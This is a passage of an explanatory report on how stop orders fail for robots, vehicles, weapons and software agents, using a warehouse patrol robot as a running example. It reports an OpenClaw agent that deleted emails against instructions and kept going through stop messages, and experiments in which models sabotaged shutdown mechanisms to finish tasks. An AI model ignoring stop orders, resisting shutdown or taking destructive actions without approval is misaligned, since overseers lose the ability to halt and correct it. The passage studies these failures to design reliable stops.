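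Two months later, a drone boat stalled unexpectedly during a Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the test. The boats came from different companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. A person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both companies declined to comment.

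Neither report describes a simple loss of radio contact. The May boats rejected what they received, and the reason for the July stall is unclear. Both reports are still evidence that a stopped machine can endanger others nearby, because the second boat would have hit the first regardless of why the first had stopped.

The collision is less relevant to the warehouse, where the robots move at walking pace and should detect an obstacle, although a forklift driver coming round a corner might not see robot 4 in time. The night of towing is more relevant, because a company that lets its robots stop anywhere needs people who can fetch them. Recovery can also be dangerous. Weeks before the July collision, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat.

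### The robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

When many machines stop for the same reason, the people who help them may not keep up. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Waymo eventually suspended its service. In at least 63 instances, people had to retrieve the cars manually.

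According to Autonomous Vehicle International's summary of Waymo's explanation, the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that choice. Waymo says its cars handled more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. But Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the answers came late. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that cars froze and caused traffic jams.

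The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Some cars may therefore have stalled because they could not reach anyone, while others were waiting for a busy person to answer. Waymo's explanation covers only the second cause, and the published figures do not separate the two.

The same thing could happen on a smaller scale at the warehouse. If a power cut switches off the access points, all six robots stop within seconds of each other. When the network returns, one supervisor who needs two minutes to check and release each robot takes 12 minutes to release them all. If he works in numerical order and robot 4 is blocking an exit, it stays there for eight minutes after the network returns. The control screen could list the robots by where they have stopped, with those in exits first.

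Waymo later told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Pulling over is a version of finishing a short segment and then stopping, but a car that had lost contact could not have received the instruction. Robot 4 should therefore be able to find a suitable stopping place without any message. Waymo has since begun updating its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

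Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now require proof that autonomous cars can cope with an earthquake. A warehouse company could ask its robot supplier for a similar demonstration, with every access point switched off during a patrol and a record kept of where the robots stop.

### Robot 4 in three awkward places

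Suppose robot 4 loses contact in the doorway of a fire exit, halfway down a loading ramp, or beside an intruder at night. The six behaviours would have these effects:

| Behaviour | In a fire exit | On a ramp | Beside an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | It blocks the exit. | It stays put if its brakes lock without power. Otherwise it may roll. | Its cameras can keep recording, but he can cover them or take the robot. |
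| Finish a short segment, then stop | It clears the exit in a few seconds. | It reaches level ground. | It may drive towards him or lose sight of him. |
| Return to base | It clears the exit but may drive against people who are leaving. | It leaves the ramp and may meet people on the way. | It loses sight of him. |
| Hold position | It blocks the exit and resists anyone who tries to push it aside. | It stays put while the battery lasts. | It keeps a fixed view of him and is harder to push away. |
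| Continue the task | It clears the exit but keeps patrolling during the evacuation. | It leaves the ramp, but a guard below may think it has stopped. | It films him only as it passes. |
| Hand over to a person nearby | A guard can move it, if one is there. | A guard can steer it down, but should not stand below it. | The nearest person is the intruder. |

A fire exit needs special care because a fire that burns through a power cable could cut off the robots just as people head for the doors. A robot that stops as soon as it loses the link could then block their way out.

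The company can mark fire exits, doorways and ramps on the robot's map as places where it must not stop after losing contact. If the timer runs out there, robot 4 drives on to the edge of the marked area and then brakes. Suppose no marked stretch of its route is longer than 10 metres. With the 3-second timeout, the farthest it can travel after its last heartbeat is:

distance = 1.5 × (3 + 0.2) + 10 + 0.5 = 15.3 metres

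This is 10 metres more than before. The robot stops after about 10.5 seconds, and if a heartbeat can wait in a queue for two seconds, the guard has to wait 13 seconds instead of 6. A clear exit is worth the extra 7 seconds, but the supervisor has to know the new waiting time. If he still uses the old one, he will send the guard in while robot 4 may be moving.

The robot's obstacle detection must still work during those last metres, so if people are walking through the exit, robot 4 may have to wait for them and could set off again a minute later. The developers could give it 15 seconds from the timeout to leave the marked area and then make it stop wherever it is. The guard would then have a definite waiting time again, about 21 seconds including the queue, reaction and braking. Because the robot can also end up stopped in the exit, it needs a release that lets a person push it aside without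 a password or a network.

That release would be dangerous on the ramp, since a robot with its brakes off could roll into the person pushing it. The release could work only where the robot measures that it is level. The brakes should lock when they lose power, because "hold position" fails once the battery is empty. A legged robot needs a different stop, such as sitting down before its motors switch off.

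When a robot loses its link near a suspected intruder, helping the guards matters more than protecting the robot. If every robot returns to its base when it loses contact, anyone with a jammer can clear the building of the robots' cameras. A robot that stops and leaves its cameras on at least preserves a recording, and its light and siren can attract a guard without using the network. The robot should not chase or block the person, because nobody can check who it is while the link is down, and it may be an employee who has forgotten their badge.

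A stopped robot can also be captured. In September 2026, Iran displayed an American underwater drone, an Anduril Dive-LD, that it claimed to have captured near the Strait of Hormuz. A US military spokesman said the drone had malfunctioned and been "dead in the water" for more than a day (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*). He did not say whether it had also lost contact. He said it had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar.

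Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had designed the vehicle for places where it expected the vehicle might be captured, according to Binnie in *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*. Luckey had reason to play down the loss, but designing for capture is sensible for patrol robots too. Robot 4 may store video, a map of the site and the secret key that signs its orders. Each robot should have its own key, because if all six share one, a thief who extracts it could forge orders to the other five.

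The risk of theft also affects how robot 4 hands over control. Anyone can be allowed to press its stop button, but steering it should require the guard's handset, connected directly to the robot by short-range radio. Otherwise the intruder could drive it away.

The best general rule for the warehouse is for the robot to leave any marked area, stop, keep its cameras running and let a guard with a handset take over. It should return to base only after someone has released it. A site with no people at night could reasonably choose a different rule, as long as the company changes the setting back before the guards arrive.

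### When a disconnected machine can use force

Robot 4 is unarmed. The developers of an armed robot also have to decide whether it may attack while nobody can tell it to stop.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, governs the American military's weapons and does not apply to private security companies. The January 2023 version defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

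A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator may not choose its own targets. The first version of the directive, from 2012, explicitly required such weapons on unmanned vehicles to be designed not to pick new targets when communications failed. But a disconnected weapon can still attack a target that an operator selected earlier.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons from choosing targets while disconnected. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Each weapon must also complete its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A weapon without a link cannot get that input, so it should end the attack. Its authority to use force then expires, much as robot 4's permission does.

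Some people want a disconnected unit to withhold all force, even against targets that a person has already approved, mainly because the situation can change after approval. The people at the target may surrender, or civilians may arrive, and a commander who learns of this cannot call off the attack. A time limit on attacks after losing contact shortens the period of risk but does not remove it. If a unit may attack for ten minutes after losing contact, a cancellation sent in the first minute may not prevent an attack in the ninth.

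Their opponents reply that an enemy could then disarm the unit with a jammer, which may cost far less than the weapon. Soldiers who relied on the unit would lose its protection during an attack, when jamming is most likely. Experience in Ukraine gives this argument some support. Chomsky reports that, according to Anduril, electronic warfare early in the conflict left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15%. Anduril sells autonomous weapons, so it benefits from this argument. The figure also does not show how many of the misses came from lost command links, since jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well.

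Links do not always fail in war. Reuters reports that Ukraine's drone boats are mainly remote-controlled and have still effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet. A robot that withholds force when its link is down could still withdraw or keep sending out warnings.

Another risk of letting a unit choose its own targets after it loses its link is that an enemy can trigger this deliberately by jamming, perhaps near civilians or the unit's own side. A unit that may only finish an attack on a target selected earlier gives the enemy less to exploit. Whether to allow even that depends largely on how quickly the approved target could change. Over five minutes, a warship at sea will probably remain the same target, but the people in a street may change.

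For a private security robot, the case for withholding force is much stronger. If an intruder jams a robot equipped with pepper spray and it doesn't spray, the company may lose some stock, but guards or police can still respond. If the robot mistakes an employee for a thief and sprays them, nobody can stop it.

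## Stop orders passed on by software agents

So far, the stop order has stayed the same message all the way from the supervisor's screen to robot 4. A software agent is a program built on a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks and may pass work to other programs. When one sits between the supervisor and the robot, it interprets the order, rewords it and chooses what to do about it, so the order can be lost even when every message arrives.

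### From the supervisor to a running process

Suppose the warehouse company adds a coordinating agent that plans the patrols of all six robots. This agent starts a sub-agent for robot 4, a second agent with a narrower task. The sub-agent uses a tool, ordinary software that sends commands to the control centre. The tool launches a patrol program, which then runs by itself. The supervisor types his orders to the coordinating agent in plain language.

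A software agent works in a loop. A conventional program sends the conversation so far to a language model, which returns text proposing an action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and starts again. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the model's text has no effect until the program executes it. A stop order can therefore work in two ways. The model can read it and propose no further actions, or the program can stop executing actions, whatever the model proposes.

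Each link in the chain can drop the order:

| Link | How the stop order can fail |
|---|---|
| Supervisor to coordinating agent | The message waits until the current task ends, or a summary of the conversation leaves it out. |
| Coordinating agent to sub-agent | The coordinating agent turns "stop robot 4 and keep it stopped" into "end the current patrol". The sub-agent ends that patrol and starts the next one. |
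| Sub-agent to tool | The sub-agent makes no new calls to the tool, but an earlier call runs to its end. |
| Tool to running process | The tool has already finished its job, and the patrol program it launched continues. |

The reply can go wrong in the same way. The sub-agent reports "patrol ended", and the coordinating agent tells the supervisor "robot 4 has stopped", although neither has read the robot's speed.

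The more agents an order passes through, the more likely it is to lose part of its content. If each of three handovers independently preserved the full order 98% of the time, about one order in 17 would arrive incomplete. Repeating the order also helps less than it does on a radio link, because a coordinating agent that takes "stop robot 4" to mean "end this patrol" may well do so every time.

### Summer Yue's inbox

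In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, let a software agent called OpenClaw work on her email. OpenClaw is open-source and takes instructions through messaging apps. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the program replaces the older part with a summary. Yue says her original instruction was lost in this step. The agent then began deleting emails, and she tried to stop it:

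| Time | Yue's message | Does OpenClaw now treat it as a stop command? |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | She asks what is going on and what the agent is doing. | No, it is a question. |
| 6:01 p.m. | "Do not do that" | Yes, since version 2026.2.24 |
| 6:02 p.m. | "Stop don't do anything" | Yes |
| 6:03 p.m. | "STOP OPENCLAW" | Yes, since version 2026.2.24 |

Meanwhile the agent ran one command after another. A comment in one command described a "nuclear option" of deleting every email in the inbox from before 15 February that was not on the agent's list of emails to keep. Another comment was an instruction to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini. She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed every process on the computer, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In the two minutes between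 her first clear order and her last, robot 4 would have travelled 180 metres.

The extent of the damage is less certain than the headlines suggest. The agent later wrote that it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

### The missing instruction

Yue's explanation was compaction, which can explain why the agent started deleting without her approval. It does not explain why the agent continued after 6:01 that evening, because she sent her stop messages after the compaction summary had been made.

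The first failure could easily happen in the warehouse. At 22:00 the supervisor tells the coordinating agent to keep robot 4 out of an aisle until he says otherwise. Over the next hour the conversation fills with camera alerts and patrol reports, and the program summarises it. If the summary leaves out the instruction, the agent may send robot 4 into the aisle at 23:00. No screen would show an error, and the network would not have lost any messages.

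The agent later told Yue that it remembered her rule and had violated it. This seems to contradict her account, but it is weak evidence of what text the model had while it was deleting emails. A model writes such a reply from the text it has at that moment, and by then Yue had complained to it about the deletions.

The agent also said it had saved a rule in its memory requiring it to show its plan and get approval before acting. A saved rule remains after the conversation ends, but it works only if the model reads and follows it. It also may not reach every agent. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that a sub-agent receives one file of general instructions but not the main agent's memory file. The sub-agent therefore does not receive the rule unless the main agent repeats it when delegating the work.

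In a safer design, the program holds every delete command until Yue presses a button, so a bad summary cannot remove the approval requirement.

### The stop messages

The way OpenClaw handles messages that arrive while the agent is working helps explain the second failure. An early version of its FAQ, *docs(faq): add stop/cancel task + Codex subscription auth sections*, says that the command "/stop" immediately aborts the current run. A queue setting determines what happens to ordinary messages. Under the setting "collect", they wait until the run has finished.

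Copies of the documentation from before and after the incident list "collect" as the default, including one stored in April 2026 by openskynet, a variant of the program. If Yue used the default and her version did not recognise her messages as stop commands, they waited in a queue while the deletion continued. The run was a loop that would continue until the old emails were gone, so the model might have received "STOP OPENCLAW" only after deleting them all.

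OpenClaw's next release supports this explanation. Its version number matches the day after Willison's post. The release added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run, and its notes give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example (OpenClaw, 2026). According to OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026), the change was meant to catch emergency stop messages "more reliably". Neither the notes nor the changelog mentions Yue, but two of the new phrases match her messages word for word.

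This is still an inference, because Yue's account does not give her software version or queue setting, or show whether the program received her messages. Under a different setting, the model could have read them and carried on deleting. It is also unclear whether "/stop" would have worked from her phone. The logs on her computer could settle most of these questions.

OpenClaw has since changed its default to "steer", which adds a new message to the current run. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the model sees the message before its next decision, but only after any tools already running have finished, including all commands the agent started in parallel. The "interrupt" setting aborts the run instead, but a user has to choose it.

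The stop phrases avoid this delay, but OpenClaw accepts them only as standalone messages. "Stop" aborts the run. Adding details, as in "Stop robot 4, a guard is going in," makes the stop slower and less certain. OpenClaw treats that as an ordinary message, so it waits for the running tool to finish and then depends on the model's interpretation.

When more than 20 messages are waiting in the queue, OpenClaw by default drops the oldest and keeps short summaries of them, so a stop order can be reduced to a summary. If the company has switched off shared steering, a guard's ordinary message waits until the supervisor's run has finished, and OpenClaw doesn't interrupt the run to announce the message.

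### Work that outlives its agent

Suppose the supervisor does manage to stop the coordinating agent. Robot 4 may continue anyway. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes how an agent's work can go on without it. The article is about testing AI systems, but the same things can happen in the warehouse:

- **Delegated tasks.** The sub-agent continues robot 4's patrol. In OpenClaw, sub-agents keep working after the agent that started them finishes or times out.
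- **Scheduled actions.** The agent has booked a patrol for 23:00, and the scheduler starts it on time.
- **Independent processes.** The patrol program runs by itself and does not need the agent.
- **Programs that start when a regular signal ceases.** A backup scheduler takes over the patrols if it hears nothing from the coordinating agent for ten seconds. The supervisor shuts the agent down at 22:14:00, and at 22:14:10 the backup sends robot 5 into the guard's aisle.

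In the last case, a program starts when a signal ends, whereas an expiring permission makes the robot stop. A company that uses both has to know how each program responds when its signal ends.

An agent's saved instructions can also outlast it. If the agent wrote "check the loading bay every hour" in a shared file, another agent may read the file the next day and follow the instruction.

Software makers differ in how much a single stop command covers. Documentation from GitHub, Anthropic and Cloudflare shows how easily a user could assume too much:

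| Command | What it stops | What may continue or return |
|---|---|---|
| "/stop" in an OpenClaw chat | The current run, its queue and its active sub-agents | Commands that the agent deliberately started in the background |
| OpenClaw's "chat.abort" without a run number | The current run and waiting messages | Sub-agents |
| Double Esc in GitHub Copilot | A running shell command or, if there is none, the current response or, failing that, background agents | Whatever comes later in that order |
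| Ctrl+C in Anthropic's Claude Code | The current input or response | Background sub-agents, which have their own key sequence |
| Cloudflare's "abortSubAgent" | One sub-agent, immediately | The same sub-agent, which restarts the next time a program calls it |

Restarting the software is not a reliable way to stop the robot either. After a restart, OpenClaw can resume unfinished sub-agents after confirming that the person who started them still has the authority. It does not resume work that someone has explicitly stopped. If a supervisor restarts the program because he can't find the stop command, robot 4 could therefore set off again.

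### Four remedies

The company can enforce the stop outside the model, keep a record of everything each agent has started, pass cancellations down the chain of agents, or withdraw the passwords and digital keys that give the agents access to other systems.

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stop outside the model | The agent's program executes nothing more, whatever the model proposes. | Work already running in other programs |
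| Record of everything started | The control centre can find the sub-agents, schedules and processes. | Anything the record leaves out. It also stops nothing by itself. |
| Cancellation down the chain | Each agent's sub-agents stop along with it. | Independent processes, and everything below a link that fails to pass the order on |
| Withdrawn credentials | The agents can no longer use the control centre or other services. | Orders that robot 4 has already accepted, and programs that need no login |

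Yue stopped the agent from outside the model by running to the Mac mini. The model did not have to read or agree to anything, but she had to reach the machine. Companies can also build such a stop into separate equipment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a platform from the chip maker NVIDIA that can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent if it tries to leave its permitted environment.

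Experiments that Perez reviews give another reason not to rely on the model. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was moved into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Perez cautions that such tests use artificial situations and show that this behaviour is possible, not that it is common. In a test with realistic, harmless tasks, resistance to shutdown appeared in about 16% of cases.

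The record matters more as agents delegate more. By default, each OpenClaw agent can have five active sub-agents, and delegation can go five levels deep, so one coordinating agent could have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents below it. Running six robots takes far fewer, but a supervisor could lose track of even 20. Lu wants the record kept where the agents cannot alter it. If the record is incomplete, the company may have to stop everything, including patrols that had nothing to do with the guard.

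Passing a stop order down a chain of agents works only if the agents report failures back up the chain. OpenClaw's "/stop" reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it failed to stop, and treats an incomplete cancellation as an error. It can also report that it found a sub-agent but did not kill it, for instance because the records do not clearly show who owns the sub-agent. If a coordinating agent shortened this report to "stop completed", the supervisor would not learn that some sub-agents may still be running.

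If an agent keeps proposing actions, the strongest remedy is to withdraw its credentials, because other systems will then reject those actions. This does not cancel a patrol that robot 4 has already stored. If the sub-agent's login is the only route to robot 4 and the company cancels it before sending the stop order, the order cannot reach the robot. If all the sub-agents share one login, cancelling it cuts off all six robots.

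### A coordinated shutdown

Because each remedy misses something, Lu proposes combining them in a coordinated shutdown. For the warehouse, the order could be:

1. The supervisor sends robot 4 a stop order directly, without going through any agent, and the control centre blocks new orders to it.
2. The control centre switches off the backup scheduler's automatic takeover, or a trusted replacement takes over any service that has to continue.
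3. The control centre stops the coordinating agent from outside. It uses the record to cancel sub-agents, pending tasks, schedules and running programs, and removes saved instructions that could restart them.
4. It withdraws the agents' credentials.
5. A separate program checks for running processes, waiting tasks and remaining access.

The first step comes before the others because the guard is waiting, and the supervisor still relies on the robot's own speed report to know that the aisle is safe. The second step has to come before the third, or stopping the agent would set off the takeover.

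Lu points out that checking a specific safety condition can be much simpler than doing the original task. For example, a program can check whether the patrol program is still running without being able to plan patrols. The check must not delay an urgent stop, though, and it covers only the conditions that someone thought to include.

Lu proposes this design but does not test it. The design depends on every part accepting cancellations, and it cannot undo what has already happened outside the company's control, such as another firm receiving a site map from the agent.

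### Who must be able to stop an agent

In the warehouse, one company might run the agent, another the control centre and a third the robots. A complete stop may need all three, and the law in 2026 gives little guidance on which of them has to provide the stop.

Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and company frameworks for AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume. The EU's AI Act requires that people can halt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar, and that the system comes to rest in a safe state. The Act also requires those who use such systems to suspend them in some circumstances, but it does not specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence.

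A Korean law on digital services provides for an emergency shutdown, but only when a government agency requests it. No AI-specific American law gives anyone the power to halt a running system. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress in July 2026.

In June 2026, the American government improvised by using export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A warehouse with an incomplete record of an agent's work could likewise have to stop everything.

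Perez proposes three measures to make stopping possible:

- a duty to maintain a working stop at every point where someone could halt an agent
- an emergency power for public authorities to order a stop at the level of infrastructure, such as the computers that agents run on
- a right for authorities and independent evaluators to see the evidence on which a stop must rest

He adds a second layer for when a stop fails, with backup channels and ways to contain the harm. For the warehouse, the first duty would matter most. If the agent company's stop failed, the supervisor could use the control centre's stop or the robot supplier's.

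Perez bases part of his case on about 1,400 reported incidents, which two language models coded independently. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means in incidents involving agents or physical harm, and the legal authority in those involving economic or social harm. The 80% probably overstates how often stops fail, because a stop that prevents all harm is unlikely to become a reported incident. But the difference in what was missing suggests that giving the supervisor a legal right to stop robot 4 would help little unless someone were also required to build him a stop that works.

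Blycha and colleagues propose a public register that ties every agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. They also argue that existing law already points towards a duty to limit an agent's authority and provide a way to revoke it. In their view, published cases of agents exceeding their instructions make this kind of harm foreseeable, so a responsible director could not approve an agent without both. Courts have yet to settle how much protection is enough. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

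A wider duty to provide stops also raises the question of who may use them. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to the owner's. An intruder in the warehouse could try the same impersonation by text message, so a program outside the model should check who is ordering the stop.

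## Why supervisors do not notice that an order failed

Most of the faults described so far leave a trace, such as a missing acknowledgement or camera footage showing robot 4 still moving down an aisle. A supervisor who looked for the trace would often find it, but he may have no reason to look if his screen shows what he expects.

### Old status on a working screen

A control screen may keep showing a robot's last report until a new one arrives. If reports stop arriving, the screen shows stale status, which is information that is no longer current.

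Suppose robot 4 pauses at a junction to let a forklift pass. At 22:13:58 it reports that it is idle, and then it loses its connection. The supervisor clicks "stop" at 22:14:00 and sees the word "idle" beside robot 4. Two seconds later the robot drives on, but the screen still shows "idle". If the screen also marks the order as "sent", the supervisor may well think the robot stopped because of the order, although "sent" means only that the message left the control centre.

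A warning about a failure can depend on the same link that failed. *An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of robots that explored mines and caves for a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The robots deliberately work beyond radio range, where the supervisor cannot monitor them. Each robot's software compares the speed it has commanded with the speed it measures. If the two differ too much, the software classifies the robot as stuck and tries to free it. If that fails, the robot notifies the supervisor, but a robot stuck out of range cannot get the notice through.

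This check would not reveal a lost stop order even with a perfect link. If robot 4 never received the order, its software is still commanding 1.5 metres per second and the robot is moving at that speed, so the check finds no mismatch. Only the control centre can compare the robot's speed with the stop order, because only it knows about the order, and it needs a current speed reading to do so.

People can also rely on each other's checks. The guard assumes that the supervisor has confirmed the stop. The supervisor assumes that the network technician would have called him about a lost connection, and the technician assumes that the supervisor can see it on his screen.

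### How much a calm screen proves

The status "idle" is evidence that robot 4 obeyed a stop order only if the screen shows it more often when the robot has obeyed than when it hasn't. Suppose a supervisor gives 1,000 stop orders, and the robot obeys 900 of them but loses contact and drives on in the other 100 cases. Suppose the control centre also changes the status to "idle" as soon as the supervisor clicks, so that the screen shows "idle" in 95% of both groups. Seeing "idle" would then not help the supervisor tell whether the robot had obeyed.

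He then sees "idle" 855 times when the robot has stopped and 95 times when it is still moving. The probability that it has stopped, once he has seen "idle", is:

855 / (855 + 95) = 90%

That is exactly what it was before he looked. The general rule, Bayes' theorem, multiplies the odds he started with by a ratio:

odds after looking = odds before looking × (chance of "idle" if the robot obeyed / chance of "idle" if it lost contact)

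Here the odds were 9 to 1 and the ratio is 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. Looking again at the same unchanging word multiplies them by 1 again, although it may make him feel more certain.

A screen that keeps the last report does better than this, provided the robot rarely stands still on patrol:

| What the screen does | "Idle" if the robot obeyed | "Idle" if it lost contact | Chance that it obeyed, given "idle" | Moving robots shown as idle, per 1,000 orders |
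|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to "idle" at the click | 95% | 95% | 90% | 95 |
| Keeps the last report from a robot that stands still half the time | 95% | 50% | 94.5% | 50 |
| Keeps the last report from a robot that stands still 5% of the time | 95% | 5% | 99.4% | 5 |

In the last row, the screen usually still shows "driving" after the robot loses contact, which should make the supervisor suspicious after a stop order. Stale status is therefore most misleading for a robot that often waits at doors, lifts and junctions. The percentages are invented, and a company would have to measure its own by disconnecting robots and recording what the screen shows.

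Likewise, a supervisor cannot conclude from a silent alarm that nothing is wrong, because an alarm program that has crashed stays silent even when there is a problem.

### An alarm failure in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, control room operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, worked for more than an hour before realising they had no working alarms. The blackout that followed spread across eight American states and part of Canada, and was the largest in North American history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

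The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs the afternoon:

| Time | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software fails. | None. The system has no alarm for the loss of its alarms. |
| 14:20 | Terminals at remote sites begin to fail. | The computer pages an IT engineer. |
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line disconnects and reconnects. | None. The operators get no alarm. |
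| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring company, phones about that line. | The operator dismisses the information. |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and the stalled alarm program moves to the backup. | The computer pages IT again. |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails. | IT staff start work but do not tell the operators. |
| 15:05 | A first major line touches a tree and fails. | No alarm. |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server. | They believe everything works, but the alarms are still frozen. |
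| 15:32 | A second major line fails. | No alarm. |
| 15:41 | A third major line fails. | No alarm. |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that the alarms are not working. | They discuss a full restart, and the operators consider it too risky. |

The IT staff did not learn of the alarm failure until 88 minutes after it happened. One operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the task force could not establish whether he wrote it then or later.

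Parts of the control room showed outdated information. While both servers were down, pens on the paper charts kept drawing a flat line at the last valid measurement, and investigators found no sign that any operator noticed. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds to do so.

The rest of the system was generally still collecting valid data, so the operators could have found the failed lines by searching their screens, but they did not know they needed to. Several callers, including a nuclear power station and the regional grid coordinator, gave them clues, which the operators discounted because they were relying on outdated information. No operator checked a caller's report against the actual state of the equipment until AEP reported that a line had disconnected and stayed disconnected.

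Diagnostics after the restart at 15:08 confirmed that every expected program was running, including the alarm program, but not that the programs were working properly. The alarm program was producing no alarms, which the IT staff could have discovered by asking the control room whether any were arriving.

The FirstEnergy blackout only partly resembles a lost stop order, because no order went missing. The operators' data connection mostly worked, but the program that should have drawn their attention to the data did not. Something similar would happen in the warehouse if robot 4 rejected a stop order and reported the rejection, but a frozen program in the control centre left the report off the screen. A robot that has driven out of range is a different case, because there is no fresh data to search. The guard may also have less than a minute to discover the problem, while the operators had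 over an hour of phone calls in which to discover their mistake.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the electricity industry's reliability council, NERC, traces the causes to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. The same reasoning applies to the warehouse. A frozen program would explain why the supervisor missed one rejection, but somebody had also decided to run the site without any warning that the program could freeze.

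### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptor missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first Patriot crew was partly cut off from its headquarters, while the second was in contact with headquarters.

On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery could reach its battalion headquarters and other units only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to headquarters. The crew did not have the widest available picture of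 the aircraft around it, and the inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado.

The battery also lacked some identification codes. Military aircraft carry a transponder that automatically replies to radio signals sent to check whether they are friendly. The battery had not loaded the unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, and the inquiry suggested that its poor connections might have made the codes harder to obtain. Its equipment for the encrypted code was working, but the Tornado's transponder did not reply. The transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. There was a procedure for flying home with a broken transponder, but the crew could follow it only if they knew theirs was broken.

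In the second shootdown, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. This time the battery did contact its command centre, but that did not correct the mistake because the centre also labelled the jet as a missile, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that two batteries had reported an incoming missile and that the centre ordered the one that appeared to be under attack to prepare to launch.

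The US Army Research Laboratory studied both cases at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who was worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports the laboratory's conclusions in more measured terms. It describes automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on an automatic system that leads people to monitor it poorly and accept its recommendations.

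Hawley also warns against blaming the operators too much. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training did not cover this. The Army's culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", and its training relied on routine drills. In Hawley's view, the operators did, in one sense, what the Army had taught them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation of the Tornado shootdown similarly found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures.

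Other reviews emphasize different problems. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) called for better voice and data communications, and noted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. SpaceNews reports that a Pentagon advisory panel thought the Patriot systems had too much autonomy and could not combine their radar data with data from other sensors.

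The Ministry of Defence says the crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide, and that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. Hawley puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The difference affects how much checking anyone could reasonably have expected of the crew.

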